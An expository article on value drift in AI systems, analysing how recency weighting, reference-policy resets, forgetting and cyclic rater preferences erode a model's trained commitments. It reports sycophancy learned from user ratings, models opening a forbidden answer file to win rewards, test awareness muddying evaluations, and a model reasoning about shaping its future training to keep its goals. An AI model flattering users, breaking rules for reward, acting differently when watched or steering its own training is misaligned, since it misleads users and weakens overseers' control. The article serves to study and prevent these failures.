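# Value drift in learning systems under changing or inconsistent feedback

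## What value drift is and how feedback shapes a system's values

Value drift is a change over time in the values a system expresses or acts on, where nobody chose the change itself. The system may be a language model, an AI agent that keeps notes between jobs, or a group of people such as a profession or a court. Feedback, meaning any signal that marks one behaviour as better than another, usually drives the change. Examples include ratings, comparisons between two answers, rewards, example answers, and the reactions of colleagues.

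Suppose a company trains an assistant to point out users' mistakes. When someone writes that antibiotics cure colds, the assistant replies that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Each month, the company collects users' ratings of the assistant's answers and trains it further on them. Users like to hear that they are right, so answers that agree with them score a little higher on average. After several rounds of training, the assistant no longer corrects anyone, although no one at the company decided that it should stop.

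This has happened to some extent in real products. In the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth traces chatbots' agreeableness to training that rewards the answers most likely to earn a "thumbs up" from human graders. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much.

The assistant's rule about mistakes was a commitment, meaning a value or rule that its makers trained or bound it to keep even if later feedback conflicted with it. Much of what a model learns is not a commitment. For example, if users come to want shorter answers, the assistant should shorten them. The raters' preference for agreement was a local consensus, meaning whatever the judges or peers that a system meets at a given time and place agree on. A local consensus may be wise or foolish, and it has influence because those judges or peers happen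 to be the ones present.

Sources use the term "value drift" differently. The Alignment Forum's *Value Drift*, a short reference entry, applies it to both people and AI systems and adds that the change often goes in directions nobody originally intended. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any shift in a model's expressed values during training, including shifts the trainer wanted. That broad sense suits a study of training, but the narrower sense of unintended shifts is more useful for asking how a system loses a value it was supposed to keep.

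### How a language model gets its values

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning after their initial training, divides that training into pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of books, websites and academic papers. Nobody rates its outputs at this stage, but people argue, praise and condemn in those texts, so a model that predicts them well has learned a good deal about which judgements tend to follow which situations. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

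Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained model into an assistant. People or another model supply example answers to a set of instructions, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. The model imitates the examples unselectively, so if they happen to dodge political questions, it will learn to dodge them too, whether or not anyone picked the examples for that reason.

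Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A judge marks the better answer in each pair, and training shifts the model towards that answer and away from the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to do this. Because training contrasts the two answers, the model can learn only from what differs between them. If both answers correct the user's mistake and one is just better written, the model learns to write better but doesn't learn to correct mistakes.

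In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or code, the scorer can be a program that checks the result. For matters of taste and conduct, it is often a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict how a person would score an answer. The reward model preserves people's tastes as they were when they made the comparisons. PPO and GRPO are two widely used algorithms for updating the model from these scores. Bhatia and colleagues classify PPO as a preference method because its reward model learns from the same kind of pairs that DPO uses directly.

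A model trained only to maximize a score can end up behaving very differently from how it began. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is an earlier version of the model, commonly the one produced by SFT. ("Policy" is the RL term for the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers.) The further the new version's probabilities move from the old ones, the more the penalty reduces the reward, at a rate the developer sets. Bhatia and colleagues describe PPO as applying the penalty as a separate term. DPO builds the comparison with the reference into its formula, and SimPO, a simpler related method, doesn't use a reference. The penalty applies to commitments and habits alike, so it holds the model near everything the reference policy did, including its faults. A large enough reward will still outweigh it.

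Developers can run further rounds of training on new feedback after release, and a self-evolving agent changes its own memory, instructions, tools or weights in response to experience in use. Chen and colleagues use "continual alignment" to mean keeping up with drifting preferences while maintaining safety constraints and consistent norms.

### How researchers measure values

A common test measures a model's stance on contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues treat a value as the hidden position behind a model's answers to questions that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as "What is the current immigration rate?" They began with 8,100 prompts by people from 75 countries, removed the factual ones, grouped the rest into 11 topics and sampled 50 questions from each, 550 in all. The model under test answers every question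 five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of these estimates, expressed as three probabilities that add up to one. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and reported 92% agreement.

Researchers can then measure change by saving copies of a model at different points in training and subtracting an earlier copy's results from a later one's. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-3B, a small open model from Meta, on a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 0.38. That share came within the margin of error of its peak after only 9% of the training steps. The researchers call the size of the change drift magnitude and the fraction of training it takes drift time. Their experiments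 start from finished base models, so they don't show how much of a value came from pretraining.

Dilemma tests look at a model's choices rather than its stances. Each prompt puts two values in conflict, and the researcher records which one the model favors. For example, a plainly anxious user might ask for a last look at a job application that overstates their experience, and the model must either raise the problem or reassure them. Choices across many such cases give a rough ranking of the model's values. These choices can differ from the model's stances. A model may endorse honesty whenever someone asks about it and still choose reassurance whenever a user is upset. A stance test on immigration would not have detected the change in the assistant that stopped correcting people.

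Both kinds of test record behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different sources. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin, but nobody could have told the difference during training. Likewise, an assistant may correct mistakes because training instilled something like a concern for accuracy, or because correction used to earn good ratings, and its answers will look the same in either case until the ratings change.

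Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a judge working from readouts of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's criticism that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour seems fair. The effect matters for drift because drift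 is measured by comparing results from different dates. If a later version recognises the test more often than an earlier one did, the difference can create a false appearance of drift or hide a real change in values.

### When feedback and a commitment part company

Feedback can change over time even when each group of raters is consistent. For example, raters in January might reward a system for correcting users, while raters in June reward it for agreeing with them. How much the January feedback still influences the system depends on recency weighting, the extra influence that newer feedback has over older feedback. Developers may introduce this weighting deliberately, for instance by discarding old ratings as stale, or it may be a side effect of training on the June data last.

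Feedback can also be inconsistent at a single point in time. Half the raters may prefer a blunt correction and half a gentle agreement, or the same rater may judge two similar answers in opposite ways. The data then contains no single value for the model to learn, so what it learns depends on who was in the pool, which prompts they saw, and how the training method combines their judgements. A small change in any of these can change the outcome, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

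Feedback can also fail to address the commitment at all. The company spends the summer training its assistant on programming tasks, none of which involves a user who is wrong about medicine. No rater disapproves of correction, but the habit may still fade because the new training adjusts the parameters that the habit relies on. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones.

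Feedback that ignores whether a rule was followed does more damage when breaking the rule helps to earn the reward. Booth describes an experiment by Goodfire, a startup that studies the internal workings of models. Its researchers set models a series of maths puzzles, gave them a file with the answers and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded only success, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. The reward neither favoured nor penalised disobedience itself, and opening the file was the shortest way to a right answer.

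In practice the three situations mix, but each requires a different test. A developer can find changed feedback by comparing ratings from different dates, and inconsistent feedback by giving several judges the same answers on the same day. Neither check detects silent feedback. To find the loss it causes, the developer has to test the old commitment again, which requires someone to remember that the commitment exists.

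### Drift, revision and correction

Values should sometimes change. Developers write down how they want their models to behave, and those documents are openly provisional. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI aims its model spec at roughly the next three months, and that Anthropic warns that its constitution for Claude "is likely to change in important ways in the future". So a model that behaves differently from its predecessor has not necessarily drifted, because its developer may have chosen the change.

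A legitimate revision is a change that people with authority over a value made deliberately, as a change to that value, for reasons they could state. Suppose the company announces that its assistant will no longer correct spelling in casual chat, because users find it tiresome. A rival's assistant stops correcting spelling too, after a year of irritable ratings that nobody examined. The two now behave identically, and no stance test or dilemma test could say which of them drifted. That takes a record of who decided what. It is also why the definition of drift needs the words "as such": the rival did choose to train on ratings, but never chose to give up on spelling. (A deliberate change can of course be illegitimate, as when an employee secretly trains a bias into a model. That is tampering, and a different problem.)

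Drift can be an improvement when a system's values were wrong from the start. An assistant trained on an outdated style guide might "correct" acceptable regional English, and feedback from annoyed users might gradually remove the habit. This change is a revision if the developer notices and adopts it, and welcome drift if nobody does. Evidence about whether anyone chose a change therefore does not settle whether it was an improvement, or vice versa.

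Preserving values is therefore a different task from preserving skills. A model that can do algebra should nearly always keep that ability. Chen and colleagues point out that methods for handling preferences have to reweight competing old and new ones, and cannot treat everything the model once learned as equally worth reusing. A method that preserves everything risks lock-in, where a set of values persists even when there is good reason to change it. Forethought argues that present choices could have lasting effects even without such a method, because the behaviour that developers specify for today's models will strongly influence the behaviour of later, more powerful ones. If so, a document meant to apply for three months may shape models for much longer.

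### Change without intent

Values can drift without the system planning it. In RL, training strengthens whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, including features that had nothing to do with why they scored well. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats this as a matter of measuring which traits become more common during RL and which training pressures cause the increase. A trait can spread this way even if the model has no preference about it and the developer doesn't know it exists.

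There are early signs of the reasoning a system would need to guard its own values. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found a model from the Chinese company Z.ai reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions might shape later versions of itself, apparently to protect goals it took to be its developers'. It did so in only one or two of every thousand runs, according to a statement from Apollo Research that thezvi quotes in *Misaligned!*. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could let a model preserve goals its developers never wanted. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's pursuit of reward during RL, which would make it a by-product of training too.

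The assistant that stopped correcting its users did not reason this way, and it would not have needed to in order to keep its commitment. A developer can mix examples from earlier training into later training (replay), raise the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, or put a rule somewhere the model cannot edit it. Replay and the penalty act on data and parameters, while the rule acts from outside the model. Whether these methods work is an empirical question, but the answer does not depend on whether the system has a goal of keeping its values.

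## Theory: why learning from recent feedback erases earlier commitments

A very simple model is enough to show how the assistant could stop correcting people without anyone wanting it to. Let M(t) be the strength of its habit of correcting mistakes after t rounds of training, where 1 is the full commitment and 0 is no correction at all. Let V(t) be the strength that the feedback in round t favours. Each round moves the assistant a fixed fraction λ (lambda) of the way towards the feedback:

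M(t+1) = (1−λ)M(t) + λV(t)

This is an exponential moving average. New feedback enters with weight λ, and every later round multiplies that weight by (1−λ), so feedback from k rounds ago has weight λ(1−λ)^k. The starting commitment shrinks in the same way, to (1−λ)^t of its original weight after t rounds. Its half-life, the number of rounds until half its weight remains, is h = ln 2 / −ln(1−λ), which is 6.6 rounds for λ = 0.1 and 69 rounds for λ = 0.01.

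Now suppose users turn against correction and V stays at 0 for 20 rounds. With λ = 0.1, the assistant keeps 0.9^20, or 12%, of its commitment. With λ = 0.01, it keeps 82% and would take about 210 such rounds to fall to 12%. The equation weights each round of feedback only by its age and has no term for why the company wanted corrections.

A small λ slows this erasure, but it also makes the system slow to follow changes that it ought to follow. Suppose the right value moves by v each round, so that V(t) = vt, and M eventually trails it by a constant distance L. The update rule gives M(t+1) = vt − (1−λ)L, while trailing by L requires M(t+1) = v(t+1) − L. These are equal only if L = v/λ. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore increases the lag from 10v to 100v.

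A large λ has the opposite fault of letting random error through. If each round's feedback has independent noise with variance σ², the variance S of M settles where S = (1−λ)²S + λ²σ², which gives S = λσ²/(2−λ).

| Rate λ | Half-life | Lag behind a moving target | Typical error from noise | Commitment left after 20 contrary rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 rounds | 10v | 0.23σ | 12% |
| 0.01 | 69 rounds | 100v | 0.07σ | 82% |

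The total error is the squared lag plus the noise variance. For small λ, it is lowest near λ = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). If the target moves by a hundredth of σ per round, the best rate is about 0.074. If it moves by a thousandth, the best rate is about 0.016. If it doesn't move at all, the rate should shrink towards zero. No single rate can both follow change quickly and filter out noise, and a developer must know how fast the target is moving to pick the best compromise. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proves a related result for systems that choose among candidate answers and receive a rating only for the one they chose. In these systems, no fixed rate of trying out alternatives does well both when users' preferences are stable and when they shift.

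An adaptive rate would help with that problem, but the calculation would still treat every gap between M and the current target as an error. For a commitment, the developer may have wanted that gap. Twenty rounds of well-founded objections can produce the same series V(t) as twenty rounds of flattery-seeking ratings, and any rule that uses only that series must respond to both in the same way.

### Recency weighting inside the optimizer

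A developer can use a moving average without intending to. Most developers of large language models update parameters with AdamW, an algorithm that combines each gradient step with weight decay, a slight shrinking of every parameter. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that the parameters are then an exponential moving average of past updates. The rate λ in that average is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, λ is 0.00003, so the average spans roughly 33,000 steps.

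Large training runs last longer than even this long memory. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) calculated how much of each stage's updates survives to the end of a run. The direct contribution of the first 40% of training decays to about zero for OLMo-7B, an open model, as does that of the first 10% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. Early data can still matter indirectly, because it determined where later training started.

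They also tested forgetting directly by inserting benchmark questions into the early training of a small model, some of them 144 times, and then continuing with fresh text. After about five times the amount of data usually recommended for a model of that size, the model did no better on those questions than on questions it had never seen. When the continued training instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting levelled off before it was complete. The model remembered questions best when their repetitions were spread evenly through training, even compared with questions concentrated near the end. The experiment shows that further training can erase the effect of old data, but it used quiz questions and did not measure whether a model's values are lost in the same way.

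Earlier data can influence a model more than the latest data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured how well finished models predicted each batch they had trained on. In a run that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak for the last 30% of steps, the model did best on data from before the cut. Updates made at a very low learning rate change the model little, however recent they are. So a developer who wants to know which feedback dominates a model needs to know the learning-rate schedule as well as when the feedback was used.

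Weight decay explains little of the forgetting in a short round of later training. A preference-training stage might last 281 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. Even with a weight decay of 0.1, that shrinks the existing parameters by at most 0.14%. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot examples faster than weight decay predicted, and forgot them even without it. Most of the forgetting in a short round must come from new updates changing the effects of earlier ones.

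### How unrelated training weakens a commitment

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different behaviours share parameters. Suppose the assistant has only two parameters, x for its general readiness to interrupt the user and y for its alertness to medical claims. It corrects medical mistakes fully when x + y = 2, and its loss on this commitment (a measure of error) is ½(x + y − 2)². Earlier training left it at x = 1 and y = 1, where this loss is zero. The company now trains it on programming tasks for users who want code without commentary. The loss on these tasks is ½x², which doesn't depend on y.

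At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and leaves y unchanged. After 20 steps, x is 0.12 and x + y has fallen from 2 to 1.12. The assistant has lost 44% of its tendency to correct medical mistakes, although nobody has rated a medical answer badly. The two aims are compatible, since both losses are zero at x = 0 and y = 2. Nothing in the programming data moves y towards 2, but replaying some medical examples would.

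The gradient of a loss, written g, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. A small step of size η on the new task changes the old loss by approximately −η(g_old · g_new), where the dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If that sum is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step that lowers the new task's loss raises the old task's loss.

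The example also shows that this rule can fail to warn that training is about to erode a well-learned commitment. At the start, the old loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the rule detects no conflict. The first step still raises the old loss slightly, to 0.005, because the loss curves upwards on either side of its minimum. The conflict appears only after that step, when the old gradient is (−0.1, −0.1), the new one is (0.9, 0), and their dot product is −0.09.

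The measured conflict between old and new gradients varies across studies of real models. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares the gradients of old and new material one parameter at a time. The two gradients had opposite signs in 50% to 75% of parameters, and the total was negative, as the conflict account predicts. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then on another. They measured the cosine of the angle between the new gradient and the old objective's gradient, which is −1 for direct opposition and 0 for a right angle. The average cosine across eight runs lay between −0.007 and +0.028, which is almost a right angle. Even so, training for harmlessness cut the model's accuracy on previously learned helpfulness comparisons from 66.1% to 55.4%. In another pairing, instruction-following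 and honesty strengthened each other.

The two findings can be reconciled, because a cosine can be very close to zero while the underlying sum is slightly negative, and a slight harm can add up over hundreds of steps. Bhandari and colleagues also took only five to eight gradient measurements per run, on an add-on set of parameters about 1% the size of the model. They consider their evidence suggestive and think that a lack of exposure to the old data may explain part of the loss. A developer could check for conflicting gradients and find none, and the model could still lose the commitment.

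In recommendation systems, the neglected preferences can belong to other people. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) describes fine-tuning a shared model on one user's new tastes. The model adapts to that user but gets worse at predicting others whose tastes haven't changed, because the latest data doesn't include them.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn over time, cites evidence that part of the measured forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. That should make a lost commitment easier to restore, but it doesn't help the user in the meantime. An assistant that knows antibiotics don't cure colds but no longer says so has still lost the commitment.

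### Fixed and reset reference policies

The penalty for moving away from a reference policy seems to defend directly against such losses, but how well it works depends on which version of the model is the reference.

Take one prompt and a set of possible answers y. The developer looks for probabilities π(y) that maximise the average reward r(y) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, where KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new policy's answers. The quantity to maximise is

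Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

with the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. That requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

For any two answers, the new log-odds equal the reference's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β, so feedback adds the same amount whatever the reference's log-odds were.

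Suppose the reference gives a 90% probability of correcting the user, or log-odds of 2.2. Each round of feedback shifts the log-odds by 0.5 towards agreeing with the user. With a fixed reference, every round starts from 2.2 and ends at 1.7, so the probability of correction drops to about 85% and stays there. If the developer resets the reference to the newest model after each round, the second round starts from 1.7, the third from 1.2, and so on.

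| Rounds of contrary feedback | Correction, fixed reference | Correction, reference reset each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 85% | 77% |
| 5 | 85% | 42% |
| 10 | 85% | 6% |

After n rounds, the model with resets has probabilities proportional to π_ref·exp(nr/β). A single round with a penalty of β/n would produce the same probabilities. Ten rounds with resets therefore make the effective penalty for moving away from the original model ten times weaker, even though β never changes and each round seems to change the model only a little.

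Feedback that only slightly favors agreement can be enough. If DPO runs to its optimum with β = 0.1, judges need to prefer agreement in just over 51% of comparisons to produce a shift of 0.5.

The example rests on several assumptions. Each round trains to its optimum, which real training seldom does. The reward difference stays the same even as corrections become rare, and the judges keep seeing both kinds of answer. The fixed-reference developer uses only the latest round's feedback. A developer who kept the reference fixed but added up the rewards from all ten rounds would get the same 6%. The example also has only one prompt, so learning from other prompts cannot affect the result.

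Resetting does much less harm if the feedback alternates. A log-odds shift of 0.5 against correction followed by 0.5 in favour takes the resetting model's rate of correcting users from 90% to 85% and back to 90%, indefinitely. The fixed-reference model swings a little further, between 85% and 94%. Real feedback rarely cancels out this evenly. If each round's direction is a coin toss, the log-odds under resetting follow a random walk, and after 100 rounds there is about a 31% chance that the assistant corrects users less than half the time. With a fixed reference, the rate never falls below 85%. If three in every five rounds go against correction, the resetting model's log-odds fall by 0.1 per round on average, and its correction rate drops below 50% after about 22 rounds.

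Resetting the reference is sound when each round of feedback brings independent evidence. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence. Hou and colleagues describe continual learning similarly, with each stage's conclusion becoming the next stage's prior. But if the same pool of raters expresses the same taste in ten rounds, resetting treats it as ten independent pieces of evidence.

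Developers have good reasons to reset the reference anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long reinforcement learning runs the penalty comes to dominate training until the model barely changes, so it periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot to let the model keep improving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) finds that resets led to solutions where the reward model was more accurate, and notes that some recent developers have dropped the penalty altogether for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that when each round of DPO uses the current model as its reference, every round that changes the model brings it closer to the policy the judges' preferences imply. This is desirable in mathematics,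 where the judge can check the answer, but it also means that training steadily removes a commitment the judges don't share.

The argument against updating the reference model is that errors accumulate. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), noisy preferences distort one round's model, which then becomes the reference for the next round. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, recommends keeping the original model as the reference when the purpose is to preserve that model's abilities. If the trained model drifts too far, the collection recommends strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

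Blending the two policies gives an intermediate result. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a reference that mixes the latest model, with weight α, and a fixed one, with weight 1−α. In the correction example, where the shift per round is constant, the log-odds then stop falling at 2.2 − 0.5/(1−α). With α = 0.5, the assistant still corrects users 77% of the time in the long run. With α = 0.9, the rate falls to 6%, the same as after ten full resets, but takes longer to get there. Above about α = 0.77, the assistant eventually agrees with users more often than it corrects them. In the paper's own model, the current model also generates the answers that judges compare. When preferences are strongly ordered and the reference is always the latest model, they prove that nearly all the probability ends up on the single most preferred answer. Giving some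 weight to a fixed reference prevents a complete collapse but may still allow something close to one.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran repeated cycles of DPO in which the latest model's answers were always preferred to the original model's. When each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and used that model as the reference, the trait grew over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle started again from the original model, the trait mostly didn't grow. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and there the growth stopped after the second cycle. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, but the experiment changed the starting parameters and the reference together, so we can't tell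 how much of the effect came from the reference alone.

### Discounting old comparisons on purpose

Some methods favour recent feedback by design. An early example is non-stationary DPO, first proposed in 2024. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) developed it for datasets collected over long periods. Ordinary DPO treats a comparison from years ago and one from last week as equally good evidence. If people have changed their minds in between, the older comparisons act as wrong labels.

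Their method multiplies the loss on each comparison by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present, t is the time of the comparison and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. This is the moving average again, with γ in place of 1−λ. At γ = 0.95, which they used in several experiments, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 time steps and has about 8% left after 50. The method changes how much each comparison counts but keeps the reference policy fixed, so the penalty still ties the result to the original model and the effects don't compound as they do with resetting.

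The theory has the same trade-off between lag and noise. Son and colleagues divide the model's error into a learning part, which grows when discounting leaves too little data, and a tracking part, which comes from data that reflects outdated preferences. In a simplified model with d parameters, they set the discount factor to γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is an upper limit on how far the true preferences move over the whole period. If B is zero, nothing is discounted. Using this formula requires knowing B, which is usually uncertain for real raters. Under drift, halving the error in their bound takes about 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for standard methods under stable preferences.

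To test the method, they simulated drift by changing the source of the preference labels. In one experiment, one reward model chose the preferred answers up to a certain time step and another chose them afterwards. In another, the preferences shifted gradually from those of survey respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the newest preferences better than ordinary DPO, by as much as 20 percentage points when most labels had flipped shortly before the end. When the preferences had not changed, the two methods performed about equally well.

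All these tests measured agreement with the latest judge. That is a fair measure if the latest judge should decide, but it can't reveal the loss of a commitment, because losing it would count as success. In one of the datasets, a reward model for helpfulness labelled the early comparisons and a reward model for safety labelled the late ones, so discounting the past made the model safer. If the order were reversed, the same formula would discount the safety labels, because the loss function includes dates and preferences but not which preferences a developer had promised to keep.

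Discounting is reasonable when the feedback concerns something present users are entitled to decide, such as the length or tone of answers, or when the facts behind an old judgement have changed. It is much riskier for rules that exist to restrain present users or raters, and also risky for rules that few people think to test. Suppose the company collected all its comparisons about medical mistakes in one early session. At γ = 0.95, those comparisons soon carry almost no weight, even if no later comparison contradicts them. A developer could exempt them from discounting, but would first have to identify them as commitments.

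Later work has mostly tried to forget more selectively. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies time decay to conversation turns, for cases where a user's earlier statements contradict the current situation. *Locate-Forget-Update*, the recommendation method, filters out old interactions that no longer fit and updates only the model layers most sensitive to the change.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's PEARL goes furthest in this direction. It is a small network that learns which of several language models' answers each user will prefer, and it leaves the language models unchanged. If a user who liked long, formal answers starts to prefer short ones, uniform discounting would lower the system's confidence about both length and formality, although only length has changed. When PEARL's error in predicting a rating is larger than usual for that user, it lowers its confidence only about the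 features involved in the error. In simulated drift on a dataset of 1,500 people and 21 language models, PEARL beat discounting and sliding-window methods by 3 to 10 points.

Applied to values, this approach would keep a commitment from being lost through disuse, but not from being overwritten when users object to it. Months of programming work would produce no surprising ratings of medical corrections, so PEARL would leave the commitment to making them unchanged. But if users began to give those corrections low ratings, PEARL would treat the large, unexpected errors as a sign of outdated preferences and relearn those preferences from the users who objected.

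## Theory: how inconsistent feedback and imperfect checks move a system

In the cases so far, the assistant lost its habit of correcting people because the ratings began to penalize it or stopped covering it. The assistant can also lose the habit when no rater's opinions change, as long as the raters disagree with one another.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant can correct them plainly, hint that they should check, or agree. A third of the raters prefer plain correction, then a hint, then agreement. Another third find plain correction rude, so they prefer a hint, then agreement, then plain correction. The rest prefer agreement, then plain correction, then a hint. Two thirds of the raters therefore prefer plain correction to a hint, two thirds prefer a hint to agreement, and two thirds prefer agreement to plain correction. These majority preferences form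 a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

Suppose the developer compares the assistant's current behaviour with one alternative each month and adopts whichever the majority prefers. The majority prefers agreement to plain correction, hinting to agreement, and plain correction to hinting. One alternative always beats the current behaviour, so the behaviour never settles. If the developer picks the alternative at random, the behaviour changes in about half of all months. If the developer holds only two votes and then stops, the order decides the result, because the option introduced last always wins. For example, plain correction beats hinting and then loses to agreement, but if agreement faces hinting first, hinting wins and then loses to plain correction.

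A reward model cannot represent such a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that rewards can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If the developer samples all three pairs equally, the best fit gives the three answers the same reward. If the developer collects comparisons only between plain correction and the hint, and between the hint and agreement, the model ranks plain correction first and predicts that 80% of raters would prefer it to agreement, when only a third do.

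Cycles need not be rare. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that, with three answers, about 6% of all possible mixes of raters produce a cycle. They also proved that, with at least three raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a distribution in which no answer is overwhelmingly better or worse than the others. Real tastes have more structure, which can prevent cycles. For example, if raters disagreed only about bluntness, and each liked an answer less the further it was from their favourite level, the middle rater's favourite would beat every other answer and no cycle could occur.

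Another way to handle inconsistent comparisons is to train on them directly, without a reward model. In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer looks for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats on average. Here that means giving each of the three answers a third of the time. During training, the model can keep circling this mixture without reaching it. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) therefore aims to make the final model converge, since averaging over all earlier versions would take too many computing resources. The mixture is stable, but an assistant that follows it would correct only a third of medical mistakes plainly, which falls well short of its commitment to correct them.

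### How far a series of majority votes can go

When raters disagree about two or more things, majority votes can in principle lead almost anywhere. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who each have a favourite point in a space of policies and prefer points closer to it. He proved that a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, unless some point beats or ties every other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any two points under much weaker assumptions, requiring only that voters' preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

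For example, an assistant's behaviour can be represented as a point on a plane, with bluntness on one axis and length of explanation on the other. Three raters each prefer behaviour closer to their own favourite point. These favourite points form an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from its centre, where the assistant starts. If the assistant's position is reflected in the line through two raters' favourite points, the reflection is as far from each of those points as the current position is, so both raters will vote for a proposal just short of the reflection. Repeating this with a suitable pair each time takes the assistant to about 2, 3.5, 5.3, 6.9 and 8.7 units from the centre after one to five votes. After the fifth vote, all three raters prefer the original assistant to the current one, even though each change won two of the three votes.

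Someone has to choose those proposals carefully. According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), McKelvey's agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however extreme. Voters must also vote sincerely each time, even when they barely prefer one option to the other.

Feld and colleagues also measured how strongly majority rule pulls towards the centre, using the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. In the example, the yolk is the circle inside the triangle, with radius 1. A single vote can move the outcome outwards by at most twice the yolk's radius, whereas two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the centre. Limiting the size of each change restricts outward movement further. With a yolk of radius 1 and steps of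 at most 6 units, one vote can move the outcome outwards by about 0.6 units when it is 10 units from the centre, and by only 0.2 when it is 30 units away. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters.

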